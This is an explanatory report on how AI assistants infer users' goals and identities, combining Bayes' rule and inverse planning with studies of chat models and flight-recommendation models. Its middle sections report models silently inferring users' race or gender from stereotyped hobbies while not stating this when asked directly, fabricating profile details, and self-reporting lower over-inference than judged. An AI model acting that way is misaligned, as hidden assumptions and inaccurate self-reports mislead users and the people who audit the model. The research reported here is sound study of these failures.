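# When a language model's guess about a person's goal should give way to what the person does

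## How a guess about someone's goal is combined with what they do

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. For example, they infer that a guest who stands up and looks around for a coat is probably leaving. Cognitive scientists study how people do this, and artificial intelligence researchers try to build the same ability into assistants so that the assistants can start helping before someone has explained everything they want.

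A person's actions alone rarely reveal their goal. Someone who fills a kettle at seven in the morning may want coffee, tea or a hot-water bottle, and an observer who has seen only that has to rely on knowledge of what people usually want at that hour. Since 2023, some researchers have taken that knowledge from large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. These models learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people live, and their guesses about typical people are often good. But when someone wants something unusual, their behavior will contradict the guess, and the assistant needs a rule for how much contradiction should make it abandon the guess.

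### Priors, likelihoods and inverse planning

The usual rule is Bayes' rule, which works with three quantities. The *prior* is the probability an observer gives to each possible goal before seeing any action. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed action if the person had a given goal. The *posterior* is the probability of each goal once the observer has combined the two. For a goal $g$ and an action $a$,

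$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(a \mid g)$$

For every goal on the list, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. When the person takes another action, the observer repeats the step with the old posterior as the new prior. Starting probabilities that come from a language model are called a language-model prior.

Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of how goals lead to actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) supplied one in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, and most later work builds on it. Planning means finding actions that reach a given goal. In inverse planning, an observer infers the goal from the actions by working out what a sensible person with each candidate goal would do, then favoring the goals that make the observed actions look sensible. This assumes that people plan approximately rationally, given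 what they believe about the world.

"Approximately" has to become a number somewhere, and the common choice is the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, write it like this:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the length of the route to goal $g$ for someone who is in situation $s$ and begins with action $a$, so a more direct action has a higher $Q$. The denominator adds up the same expression over all available actions, which makes their probabilities sum to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person prefers a shorter route. At β = 0 the person picks at random. If only two actions are available and one makes the route a step shorter, the person takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

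β looks like a fact about how careful the person is, but it also decides how much the observer learns from each action. Someone who acts at random reveals nothing about their goals. Someone who always takes the shortest path reveals a great deal with every step. An observer who sets β too high will therefore read a stray movement as strong evidence, and one who sets it too low will shrug off a deliberate choice.

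### The odds form

For comparing two goals there is a handier version of Bayes' rule. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Bayes' rule* derives it in a few lines: write the rule once for each goal, divide one by the other, and the rescaling term cancels. With several actions it becomes

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(g_2 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid g_1)}{P(a_i \mid g_2)}$$

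The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the product of the Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable an observation is under one goal than under the other. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each action is independent of the others given the goal. A person who takes out a bowl and then carries it to the counter has made roughly one choice, and counting it twice exaggerates the evidence. The softmax model deals with this by recomputing the probabilities in each new situation.

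In one item from Ying and colleagues' experiment, Alice is a contestant on an obstacle course with three trophies. Gold is 2 steps east of her, silver 3 steps south and bronze 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. NIPE's prior for each trophy is inversely proportional to its distance, which gives 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze before she moves. Her first three steps fit silver and bronze equally well, so the Bayes factor between those two is 1 and the observer learns only that gold is unlikely. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy. The prior odds of silver to bronze were 5 to 3, so bronze becomes the more probable goal if that step is more than 5/3 times as probable for a person heading to bronze as for a person heading to silver, which is true for any reasonable β. The human participants and NIPE both favored bronze, the goal with the lowest prior. GPT-3.5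 and GPT-4, when the researchers asked them directly, favored silver.

The method also needs to identify actions with a Bayes factor near 1, because these should leave the guess unchanged. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) illustrates this with a short story. Carol watches a colleague, also called Alice, choose lunch on four occasions so that she can book a restaurant for Alice's birthday. A language model generated Alice's choices. Alice eats something she especially likes, Thai food, only once. On another occasion she is in a tiny town that has only fast food and doughnuts, and on another she is ill. The paper's system, which estimated how probable each lunch was under each possible taste, assigned about 37% probability to Thai or Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences. A language model that went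 straight from the story to the answer assigned 62% to comfort food, cheap food or simple home cooking, because it treated a lunch that anyone would have eaten in that town as evidence about Alice's tastes.

### Where the prior comes from

An observer needs a prior because a few actions usually fit many goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with standard test problems, such as stacking blocks and driving trucks. Its block-stacking problems have about 20 candidate goals, and an observer who sees a tenth of the plan sees fewer than two actions. One well-established method uses no language model and counts how many of a goal's unavoidable steps have already happened. Across all the types of problem, its top answers included the right goal 45% of the time when it saw a tenth of the actions, and 99% of the time when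 it saw all of them, by which point an assistant has nothing left to help with.

A second reason to use a prior is that some goals fit anything a person does. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose goals for a person moving around a simulated home, and rewards it when the proposed goals make the person's actions probable. With that reward alone, the model can score well by proposing that the person wants every object in the house, because that goal fits whatever they pick up. A prior that gives such a goal a low probability prevents this.

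For a long time, researchers either did without an informative prior or wrote one by hand. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which uses goal inference to design cartoon animations, starts with equal probabilities for all goals because the viewer knows nothing about the characters yet. NIPE's rule about nearer trophies is a hand-written prior that makes sense for trophies. Neither approach works well in a real home or office, where a person might want hundreds of different things and nobody has listed them or assigned them probabilities.

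Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, were the first to propose using a language model as a prior over goals in particular. They wanted to explain how people spontaneously infer someone's goal in a rich environment without a list of possible goals. They hypothesized that people bring informative expectations that depend on the context, and they used language models prompted with the context to stand in for those expectations in an inverse-planning model, which infers goals from actions. The language models both proposed goals and weighted them, and were more useful than a prior built from the structure of the problem alone. A prior that imitates what people in general expect of others is a good model of a human observer, but the study was not designed to test whether it suits a particular user.

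Later systems use the language model in different parts of the formula, and often not for the prior. Gelpí and colleagues have GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and give each a probability, but the main results of their first study use equal probabilities, and the results with GPT-4o's probabilities are in an appendix. They also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the procedure then entrenches. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have the language model write the whole model of the situation, including the list of possible goals. They then give each goal the same prior probability. For the robot builder in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), the language model takes the place of the likelihood.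 It predicts what the human partner would do under each possible target shape and compares the predictions with what the partner did.

MindZero is the clearest recent case of a language-model prior in the strict sense. In its household tasks, a language model scores how plausible each proposed goal is, and putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a very low score. A simulated helper working from the inferred goals sped up the chores by 19.1%, a modest gain over the 17.0% for a version trained without the prior. MindZero uses the prior during training. The finished model outputs goals and probabilities in a single pass, so there is no separate prior that could be given less weight for a user who does keep apples in the dishwasher.

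Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models could infer a person's goal directly from the observed actions, without Bayes' rule. They gave the models the candidate goals and the actions, asked for a probability for each goal, and counted an answer as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

| Recognizer | Correct with 10% of the actions | Correct with all the actions |
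|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Counting unavoidable steps (no language model) | 45% | 99% |

They interpret the GPT-4o row as showing that the model stays anchored to its world knowledge however much evidence it gets. That may be slightly too strong. In the block-stacking problems, GPT-4o's average answer fell from 5.3 tied goals to 2.0 as it saw more, so the actions did change its output, though they didn't make it much more accurate. The low-evidence column also favors models that give several tied goals, because an answer with five goals has five chances to be right. Still, the models' results differ widely, and size and recency don't fully explain the differences, since the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time.

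Doing the multiplication outside the language model removes one source of this trouble. When Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-3.5 estimate the likelihoods but computed the posterior in ordinary code, the results correlated at 0.62 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. When GPT-3.5 also did the multiplication, there was no correlation. For GPT-4o, the correlation was about the same either way (0.94 with code, 0.97 without). With a strong model, then, an explicit Bayes' rule is useful mainly because it keeps the prior visible, so a designer can see how much it counts and change it.

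### A kitchen and an unlikely breakfast

An invented example shows how the unmodified rule handles an unusual user. A kitchen assistant considers four drinks the user might want at breakfast, and its language-model prior assigns probabilities of 0.90 to coffee, 0.08 to tea, 0.019 to hot chocolate and 0.001 to broth. This user wants broth, and occasionally does something that suggests it, such as taking a soup bowl instead of a mug or reaching for the salt. Each such action has probability 0.5 if the goal is broth and 0.1 if it is any other drink, a Bayes factor of 5 in favor of broth.

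These figures come from the softmax rule with β = ln 5, or about 1.61. Suppose the user always has six possible moves, one of them a step better for the current goal than the other five, and the best move for broth is never the best one for the other drinks. The rule then gives the best move a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1.

The prior odds are 900 to 1 for coffee over broth, and every telling action divides them by 5.

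| Telling actions so far | Odds, coffee to broth | Probability of coffee | Probability of broth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 180 to 1 | 0.896 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 0.879 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 7.2 to 1 | 0.801 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.554 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 1 to 3.5 | 0.218 | 0.758 |
| 6 | 1 to 17 | 0.054 | 0.940 |

The assistant starts to think broth is more likely than coffee only at the fifth action that points to broth. Its belief in coffee hardly changes over the first two and then falls sharply over the next three. This must look obstinate to the user, because the assistant would still start the coffee machine after a bowl, salt and two more clear hints.

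If the prior is accurate, though, the assistant is right to wait. In a million breakfasts, about 900,000 are coffee breakfasts, and in 90 of those the user happens to take four actions in a row that suggest broth (0.1 to the fourth power is one in ten thousand). About 1,000 are broth breakfasts, and some 62 of those show the same four actions. An assistant that switched to broth after four such actions would therefore be wrong more often than right. After five, the counts are 9 and 31, so switching is the better choice.

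The number of actions needed is the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the logarithm of the Bayes factor, rounded up. Because of the logarithm, a much more extreme prior adds relatively few actions. If the language model had given broth a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, broth would overtake coffee at the ninth action, four later. If it had given broth a probability of zero, this would never happen, since zero times anything is zero. The number of actions also depends heavily on β. With the same six moves and the original prior, broth would overtake coffee at the third action if β were 3, and at the fourteenth if β were 0.5. An assistant that seems too attached to its prior may instead be using too low a β, which means it assumes its user acts less purposefully than they do.

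### Three reasons why behavior contradicts the guess

When the user's actions repeatedly conflict with the most likely goal, there are three possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

*The prior is wrong for this user.* This can happen in two ways. The prior may be right about people in general while this user is the one in a thousand, in which case the assistant can do no better than the table above without knowing more about the user. Or the prior may be wrong about the whole population the user comes from. If one breakfast in fifty is broth where this user lives, and coffee still has about 0.9, the correct odds are 45 to 1 and the assistant should have switched at the third action. Because the language model's prior is wrong, the assistant makes two extra mistakes each time breakfast is broth.

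*The model of behavior is wrong.* The user may want coffee, but in this house the mugs are behind the soup bowls, so the bowls come out every morning. Taking them out looks like evidence for broth but carries no information about the goal. An assistant that keeps multiplying the odds of broth by 5 will be 76% sure of it after five such actions, because it trusts the evidence too much. Softmax models are prone to one version of this error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the standard Boltzmann model accounts only for low-level mistakes in choosing an action. The paper's own model adds mistakes about the goal itself and limits on how far ahead a person plans. A user who has misremembered a recipe carries out the wrong plan quite efficiently instead of making random mistakes, so every step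 looks deliberate.

*The true goal is not on the list.* The user may be making poached eggs. Bayes' rule cannot detect this, because it always divides a total probability of 1 among the four drinks. The explainer *bayes rule odds form* notes that the relative odds among listed hypotheses are correct regardless of how much probability belongs to unlisted ones. This is convenient for comparing a few main hypotheses, but it also means the odds give no warning when the true one is missing. Suppose the user's actions have probability 0.05 under broth and 0.01 under each of the other drinks. All four goals predict the behavior badly, yet the Bayes factor is still 5 and the table is the same. Only the raw likelihoods would show the poor fit. One response is to add goals to the list as the person acts. The system in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) does this while watching someone build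 words out of lettered blocks, so that an "i" on top of an "n" suggests "pink".

A wrong prior, a wrong model of behavior, and a goal the assistant hasn't considered can look identical to the assistant, because in each case five telling actions conflict with a strong prior. But a wrong prior is a reason to give the prior less weight, a wrong model of behavior is usually a reason to give the actions less weight, and neither adjustment fixes a missing goal. The assistant can also switch between explanations indefinitely, since "wants broth and acts sensibly" and "wants coffee and acts oddly" can fit the same morning's actions equally well.

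So a language model doesn't need a special remedy just because a user has contradicted its guess. When the prior and the likelihood are both sound, ordinary updating already lets the evidence win at the right speed. Flattening the prior, or mixing it with a more even one, would then make the assistant worse on average across its users, even if it pleased the user with the soup bowl. Only a specific doubt about the prior, the model of behavior or the list can justify such changes or stopping to ask.

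## Chat models that guess who the user is from stereotypes

One reason to doubt a language model's guess is that it may fit the group a person seems to belong to better than it fits the person. A chat assistant usually doesn't know a user's age, gender or background, but it reads about their hobbies and favorite foods, and its training text is full of stereotypes about who likes what. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested how strongly these stereotypes shape a chat model's picture of the user, and whether they still do after the user has said who they are.

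The experiment resembles the kitchen example because an expectation about typical people conflicts with evidence that this person is different. Here, though, the model guesses the user's identity instead of a goal, and the evidence comes from what the user says instead of what they do. Earlier work that the paper cites found that users get longer and more detailed answers when a model assumes they are men than when it assumes they are women.

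### Scripted users

The researchers wrote the users' side of 14,000 conversations from templates, so they knew what each model had been told about each user. They ran the conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Each conversation opens with an introduction, followed by six rounds in which the user mentions something and asks for advice. A user might say that miso soup is their favorite food and ask what else to try.

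The 13 groups cover four age bands, three genders, four racial groups, and high and low income. For 12 of them the researchers collected 404 stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from social science articles. They found none for non-binary people, who therefore appear only as users. There are four types of conversation:

- no stated identity and neutral topics, such as bread (250 conversations)
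- no stated identity and topics stereotyped for one group (3,000)
- a stated identity and neutral topics (3,250)
- a stated identity and topics stereotyped for a different group (7,500)

Two of the measurements look inside the model. For both, the researchers add an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the race of this user is". A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations at that point (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts a group from a weighted sum of them. It can also predict "no information". The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, so the probes never saw a stereotyped hobby in training. *Surprisal* measures how unexpected the model finds a word $w$ as the next one:

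$$s(w) = -\log P(w \mid \text{conversation and unfinished sentence})$$

The researchers count how often the user's group has the lowest surprisal among the possible groups.

The other two measurements use the model's answers to direct and indirect questions. A direct question might be "What is my race?" An indirect question asks for something that depends on the same information, such as a story about the user at a festival from their culture. A keyword search then checks which groups the model's answer mentions.

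The models inferred an identity for users who hadn't stated one. After six Asian-stereotyped topics, Gemma's probe predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in fewer than 3% of their answers. Indirect questions revealed more. After Hispanic-stereotyped topics, 34% of Llama's answers to indirect questions mentioned a Hispanic identity, compared with none after neutral topics. So a user who asks the assistant what it has assumed will probably learn nothing, even when the assumption is affecting other answers.

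### When the topics contradict the user

The conversations with a stated identity and conflicting topics are the most relevant to this report's question. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the probe predicted the stated group after six rounds, then the percentage in which it predicted the stereotyped group. In the remaining cases, it predicted another group or "no information".

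| User's stated identity and topics | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male-stereotyped topics | 69 / 29 | 55 / 39 | 2 / 6 |
| Man, female-stereotyped topics | 56 / 41 | 61 / 29 | 42 / 0 |
| Non-binary, female-stereotyped topics | 37 / 60 | 89 / 1 | 31 / 0 |
| White, Asian-stereotyped topics | 32 / 68 | 43 / 54 | 83 / 0 |
| Black, Hispanic-stereotyped topics | 24 / 74 | 99 / 1 | 68 / 9 |
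| Asian, white-stereotyped topics | 99 / 1 | 82 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| Low income, high-income topics | 90 / 10 | 94 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

Gemma is the most affected. For non-binary users, white users, and users with Asian- or Hispanic-stereotyped interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. White-stereotyped topics had little effect on its predictions. Llama kept most stated racial identities but often lost the stated gender. OLMo has a different problem, which is that it loses the stated identity without needing a stereotype to replace it. Its probe identified only 9% of women correctly even when the topics were neutral, so stereotypes explain little of the 2% in the table. For men, accuracy fell from 81% to 42%, but the probe predicted "female" for none of the lost cases.

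To see how much six topics should count against a plain statement, suppose one in a thousand users who write "I'm a man" isn't one, and each topic is twice as common among women as among men. The statement alone gives odds of 999 to 1. By the odds rule, the six topics divide those odds by 2⁶, or 64, leaving about 16 to 1, so an ideal observer would still answer "man" in every such conversation. The topics would outweigh the statement only if each were more than three times as common among women, and even that threshold assumes the topics are independent, which hobbies aren't. Correct updating therefore seems unlikely to produce Gemma's 41%.

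The probes may exaggerate the effect. A probe that learned to detect the word "Asian" in introductions might also respond to mentions of miso soup, regardless of what the model inferred about the user. Gemma's age probe predicted a child in every conversation with neutral topics and no stated age, which is a reason to doubt its output. For gender, however, the surprisal results also suggest the effect. When men discussed female-stereotyped topics with Llama, "female" had the lowest surprisal in 69% of conversations, compared with 36% for neutral topics.

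The answers changed less than the internal measurements, and the change was often an omission. When Black users asked Gemma what race they were, it mentioned the right one 72% of the time after neutral topics and 18% after Hispanic-stereotyped ones, but it never called them Hispanic. Gemma's indirect answers did sometimes name the wrong gender, mentioning only the stereotyped one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the user's gender and the topics.

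### Steering the model back

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took the probe's weights $w_d$ for the group $d$ that the user had named, multiplied them by a factor $N$, and added the result to the activations $h$ in ten of the model's layers:

$$h' = h + N w_d$$

For men with female-stereotyped topics, this raised the share of conversations in which Gemma gave "male" the lowest surprisal from 51% to 100%. According to the paper's summary, the stated group came first in more than 77% of conversations, but the detailed results show lower shares for some users, at about 69% for Hispanic users of Gemma with Asian- or Black-stereotyped topics and 53% to 55% for non-binary users of Llama. Too large an $N$ also ruins the text, and in one example Gemma got stuck repeating a phrase about a son.

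This correction requires someone to supply the right identity. When users hadn't stated one, the researchers steered toward "no information", the closest the study comes to making the guess less confident. This mostly failed. For example, the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned a Hispanic identity after Hispanic-stereotyped topics rose from 34% to 42%.

In Bayesian terms, the stereotype enters mainly through the likelihood, here $P(c \mid d)$ for conversation topics $c$ and a group $d$. Llama's probe mostly predicts "no information" until the stereotyped topics arrive, so the trouble lies in the reading of the cues. Tempering the prior $P(d)$ would leave that untouched. The stereotype can still reach a prior over goals at the next step, if an assistant uses the inferred group to guess what the user wants:

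$$P(g \mid c) = \sum_d P(g \mid d)\,P(d \mid c)$$

An assistant that built its goal prior this way would start with a stereotyped guess before the user's first action, and tempering could help at that stage. But the experiment measured only the second factor in the sum. It is good evidence of stereotyped inference, but it doesn't show how many actions it would take to overturn a stereotyped goal.

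This two-step account may be too simple. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signaled the same groups to three models through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and measured how each cue shifted the models' medical, salary and legal advice compared with no cue. The shifts from different kinds of cue for the same racial group correlated at only about 0.66, while the shifts from the same kind of cue for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98. If models simply inferred a group and then applied what they associate with it, the first correlation should be higher than the second. Some of what looks like a belief about the user may therefore be a reaction to wording, and results for hobbies may not carry over to names. One of the three models was GPT-5.2, so this isn't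 only a weakness of small models.

### Invented profiles

Newer models also go well beyond what users tell them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked for personalized writing, such as a gift idea, a dating profile or a description of the user's home. Fifty users fit the stereotype of their job or demographic group, fifty defied it, and fifty were neutral. Derek, one of those who defied it, is a kindergarten teacher who knits scarves and deadlifts 500 pounds.

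A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four classes: stated in the facts, reasonably inferred from the facts in one step, stereotype, and fabrication. The last two classes count as *over-inference*. A human who checked 400 claims without seeing Claude's labels agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

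| Users | Stereotype | Fabrication | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models had a lower over-inference rate for counter-stereotypical users than for stereotypical ones, by 4 to 10.5 percentage points, which shows that the models respond to the individual to some extent. If they had relied only on Derek's job, they would have made as many stereotyped claims about him as about any other kindergarten teacher. Instead, the share of stereotyped claims was 40% lower for users like him, while fabrication was only 8% lower.

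The judge classified claims using only the three revealed facts, so a guess about Derek that happened to be right still counts as over-inference. The 37.0% is therefore not an error rate, and the comparison doesn't show that the models were more accurate about unusual people. Part of the gap may also exist because a powerlifter who knits gives a writer more material than a nurse who does yoga.

A small pilot in the same study tested whether models revise their guesses about a user when later evidence contradicts them. The models kept a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation and were told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described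 visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot had only two users, and its instructions favored keeping entries, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, an assistant that stores its guesses as facts may no longer treat them as open to revision. Experiments in which an assistant sees a user make repeated choices, such as picking one flight after another, test such updating more directly.

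The study had each model classify the claims in its own answers. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference (13%) and the highest rate according to the judge (49%). Across the 12 models, self-reported and judged rates had a rank correlation of −0.60, so models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher judged rates. With only 12 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes no relationship. The self-reports were more useful within a single model, where they separated its worse answers from its better ones with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model's own audit might therefore help decide which of its guesses to distrust, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models or for giving one model's prior more weight than another's.

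### Are group base rates just good statistics?

*Base rates*, the frequencies of a trait in different groups, would justify the models' guesses as a matter of accuracy, provided the frequencies are right. If most people who knit are women, an observer who knows only that someone knits should guess a woman. But the items in the scripted conversations don't guarantee correct frequencies, because the researchers accepted mere stereotypes as well as real preferences.

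People use base rates competently, according to experiments by Cao and colleagues (2019). *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) re-analyzes those experiments and repeats them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man is the doctor, then learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Their revised estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own numbers, and the models also updated in the right direction.

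People object when someone else does this. In a second task, the man and the woman have both performed surgery, and a "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. In the original study, 93% of participants considered the two equally likely, and they rated Person X poorly for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. They rated Person X less harshly when the job was butcher or construction worker, although the statistical argument has the same form, so they were apparently not objecting to the arithmetic. The models were harsher than humans in an experiment that combined a probability task with a rating task, where the median ratings on a seven-point scale were 3 to 4 from humans, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji call using base rates while condemning others for it "Bayesian hypocrisy".

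The charge of inconsistency is weaker for the models than it looks. In at least 99% of trials of the hospital task, they estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, performing surgery would prove that someone is a doctor, and gender would add no information. Person X is therefore wrong by the models' own estimates, so it is consistent for them to rate Person X low on accuracy. The human participants thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so by their estimates Person X's judgment has a little statistical support.

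The size of the remaining gap between the man and the woman depends on the strength of the evidence. GPT-4o's median starting estimate was 73% that the man is the doctor and 27% that the woman is. Suppose 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, a Bayes factor of 30. Someone who has performed surgery is then the doctor with probability 98.8% if they are the man and 91.7% if they are the woman. The gap has shrunk from 46 points to 7, and with a Bayes factor of 1,000 it would be 0.2 points. Evidence about an individual should far outweigh a base rate whenever its Bayes factor is much larger than the prior odds against what it supports. A user's plain statement about themselves nearly always meets that standard, but a single hobby rarely does. Base rates can therefore justify a guess about a user who has said nothing, but not treating a man as a woman after he has said he is a man.

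Guesses based on accurate base rates can still be unfair. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a group want one thing and 20 want another, and an assistant has no other information about them. Assuming the common goal every time is the most accurate rule, but all 20 of its mistakes affect the minority. Tossing a coin would make about 50 mistakes, 40 with the majority and 10 with the minority, which spreads the errors evenly but helps few people. Whether the minority's burden is acceptable depends on how much a mistake harms them and how easily they can correct it, and Bayes' rule has no term for either. Mistakes are hardest to correct when the guess is hidden, as when Llama refused to name a user's background but wrote it into their stories.

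## Flight assistants that watch a user's choices

Few users describe their tastes to an assistant, so it usually has to infer them from repeated choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this when recommending flights. The task is small enough for a program to compute the correct Bayesian answer, so the researchers could measure how far each model fell short of it.

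### Five choices among three flights

Each simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which the assistant never sees. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. After every round, the researchers also test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. The accuracy figures below come from these tests, except for those of the human participants who also played the assistant. Their figures come from their recommendations in the five rounds.

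A user's preferences are four weights, one per feature, each equal to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The user takes the flight $o$ with the highest reward,

$$r(o;\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\theta_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

where $\phi_k(o)$ is the value of feature $k$ on a scale from 0 to 1. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, and leaving out the user who cares about nothing gives 624 users.

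The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. A choice has likelihood 1 under a set of preferences that makes the chosen flight the best of the three, and 0 otherwise, so each round rules out the sets that don't fit the user's choice. The program then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average.

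In the paper's illustration, a user passes over a $100 flight with two stops for a nonstop one that costs $750 and takes less than half as long. In the next round they again choose the fastest and most expensive flight. These choices rule out someone who cares only about saving money, but they are equally consistent with a traveler in a hurry and one who enjoys paying more. Common sense strongly favors the first, but the Bayesian Assistant is right to ignore it because the simulated users include every type equally often. The task therefore measures how well a model updates on the user's choices, and on average a model gains nothing from knowing what real travelers want.

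| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing is right 33% of the time. Every simulated user has a counterpart with opposite tastes, and the two never want the same flight except in ties, so an assistant that ignores the user can't average more than 50%. Llama 3 70B must therefore have learned something from the choices, although after five of them it was only as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant after one. The smallest models' 37% might be expected from a model that learned nothing. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Can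 Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* (2024), found that the accuracy of Gemma 2 models stayed constant as they saw more choices.

The researchers also tested Gemma 2 9B with 30 rounds instead of five, told it to reason step by step, and replaced the descriptions with plain numbers. None of these changes helped. However, all the models in the table are now old, and the study didn't include models trained to reason at length before answering.

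### How much of this is the prior's fault

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), which summarizes the pair's study with Qiu and colleagues, reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. To test whether such assumptions still reduced accuracy after several rounds, Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B what it expected a user to prefer before it had seen any choices, and measured how far each simulated user was from that expectation. Its accuracy after five rounds was about 10 percentage points lower for each unit of distance, and the most distant users were about 2 units away. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy did not fall with distance from its own prior. In one example, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out.

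The same prior was useful with real people. The researchers asked 500 participants for their flight preferences and then had them choose flights. Most said they preferred cheaper ones, and the untrained models did well from the start. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those stated by some participant, Gemma's accuracy was around 60% instead of 37%, but it still didn't learn. In a test that scored answers against the participants' stated preferences, Gemma began with the best accuracy of any assistant and got worse as it saw more choices.

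The prior can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into Gemma's prompt, Gemma only had to pick the matching flight, and it was right 38% of the time. So a bad recommendation from a small model is poor evidence that it failed to update its belief about the user, because it may hold a reasonable belief and fail to act on it.

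### Learning from a teacher that is still unsure

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, training them further on examples of the task. They generated 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user, in two versions. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the conversation knows the user's preferences and always recommends the right flight. In *Bayesian teaching*, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations, some of which are wrong. Each cell shows accuracy after one round, then after five.

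| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 37% | 50% / 61% | 57% / 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% / 38% | 48% / 62% | 57% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 37% | 43% / 53% | 55% / 68% |

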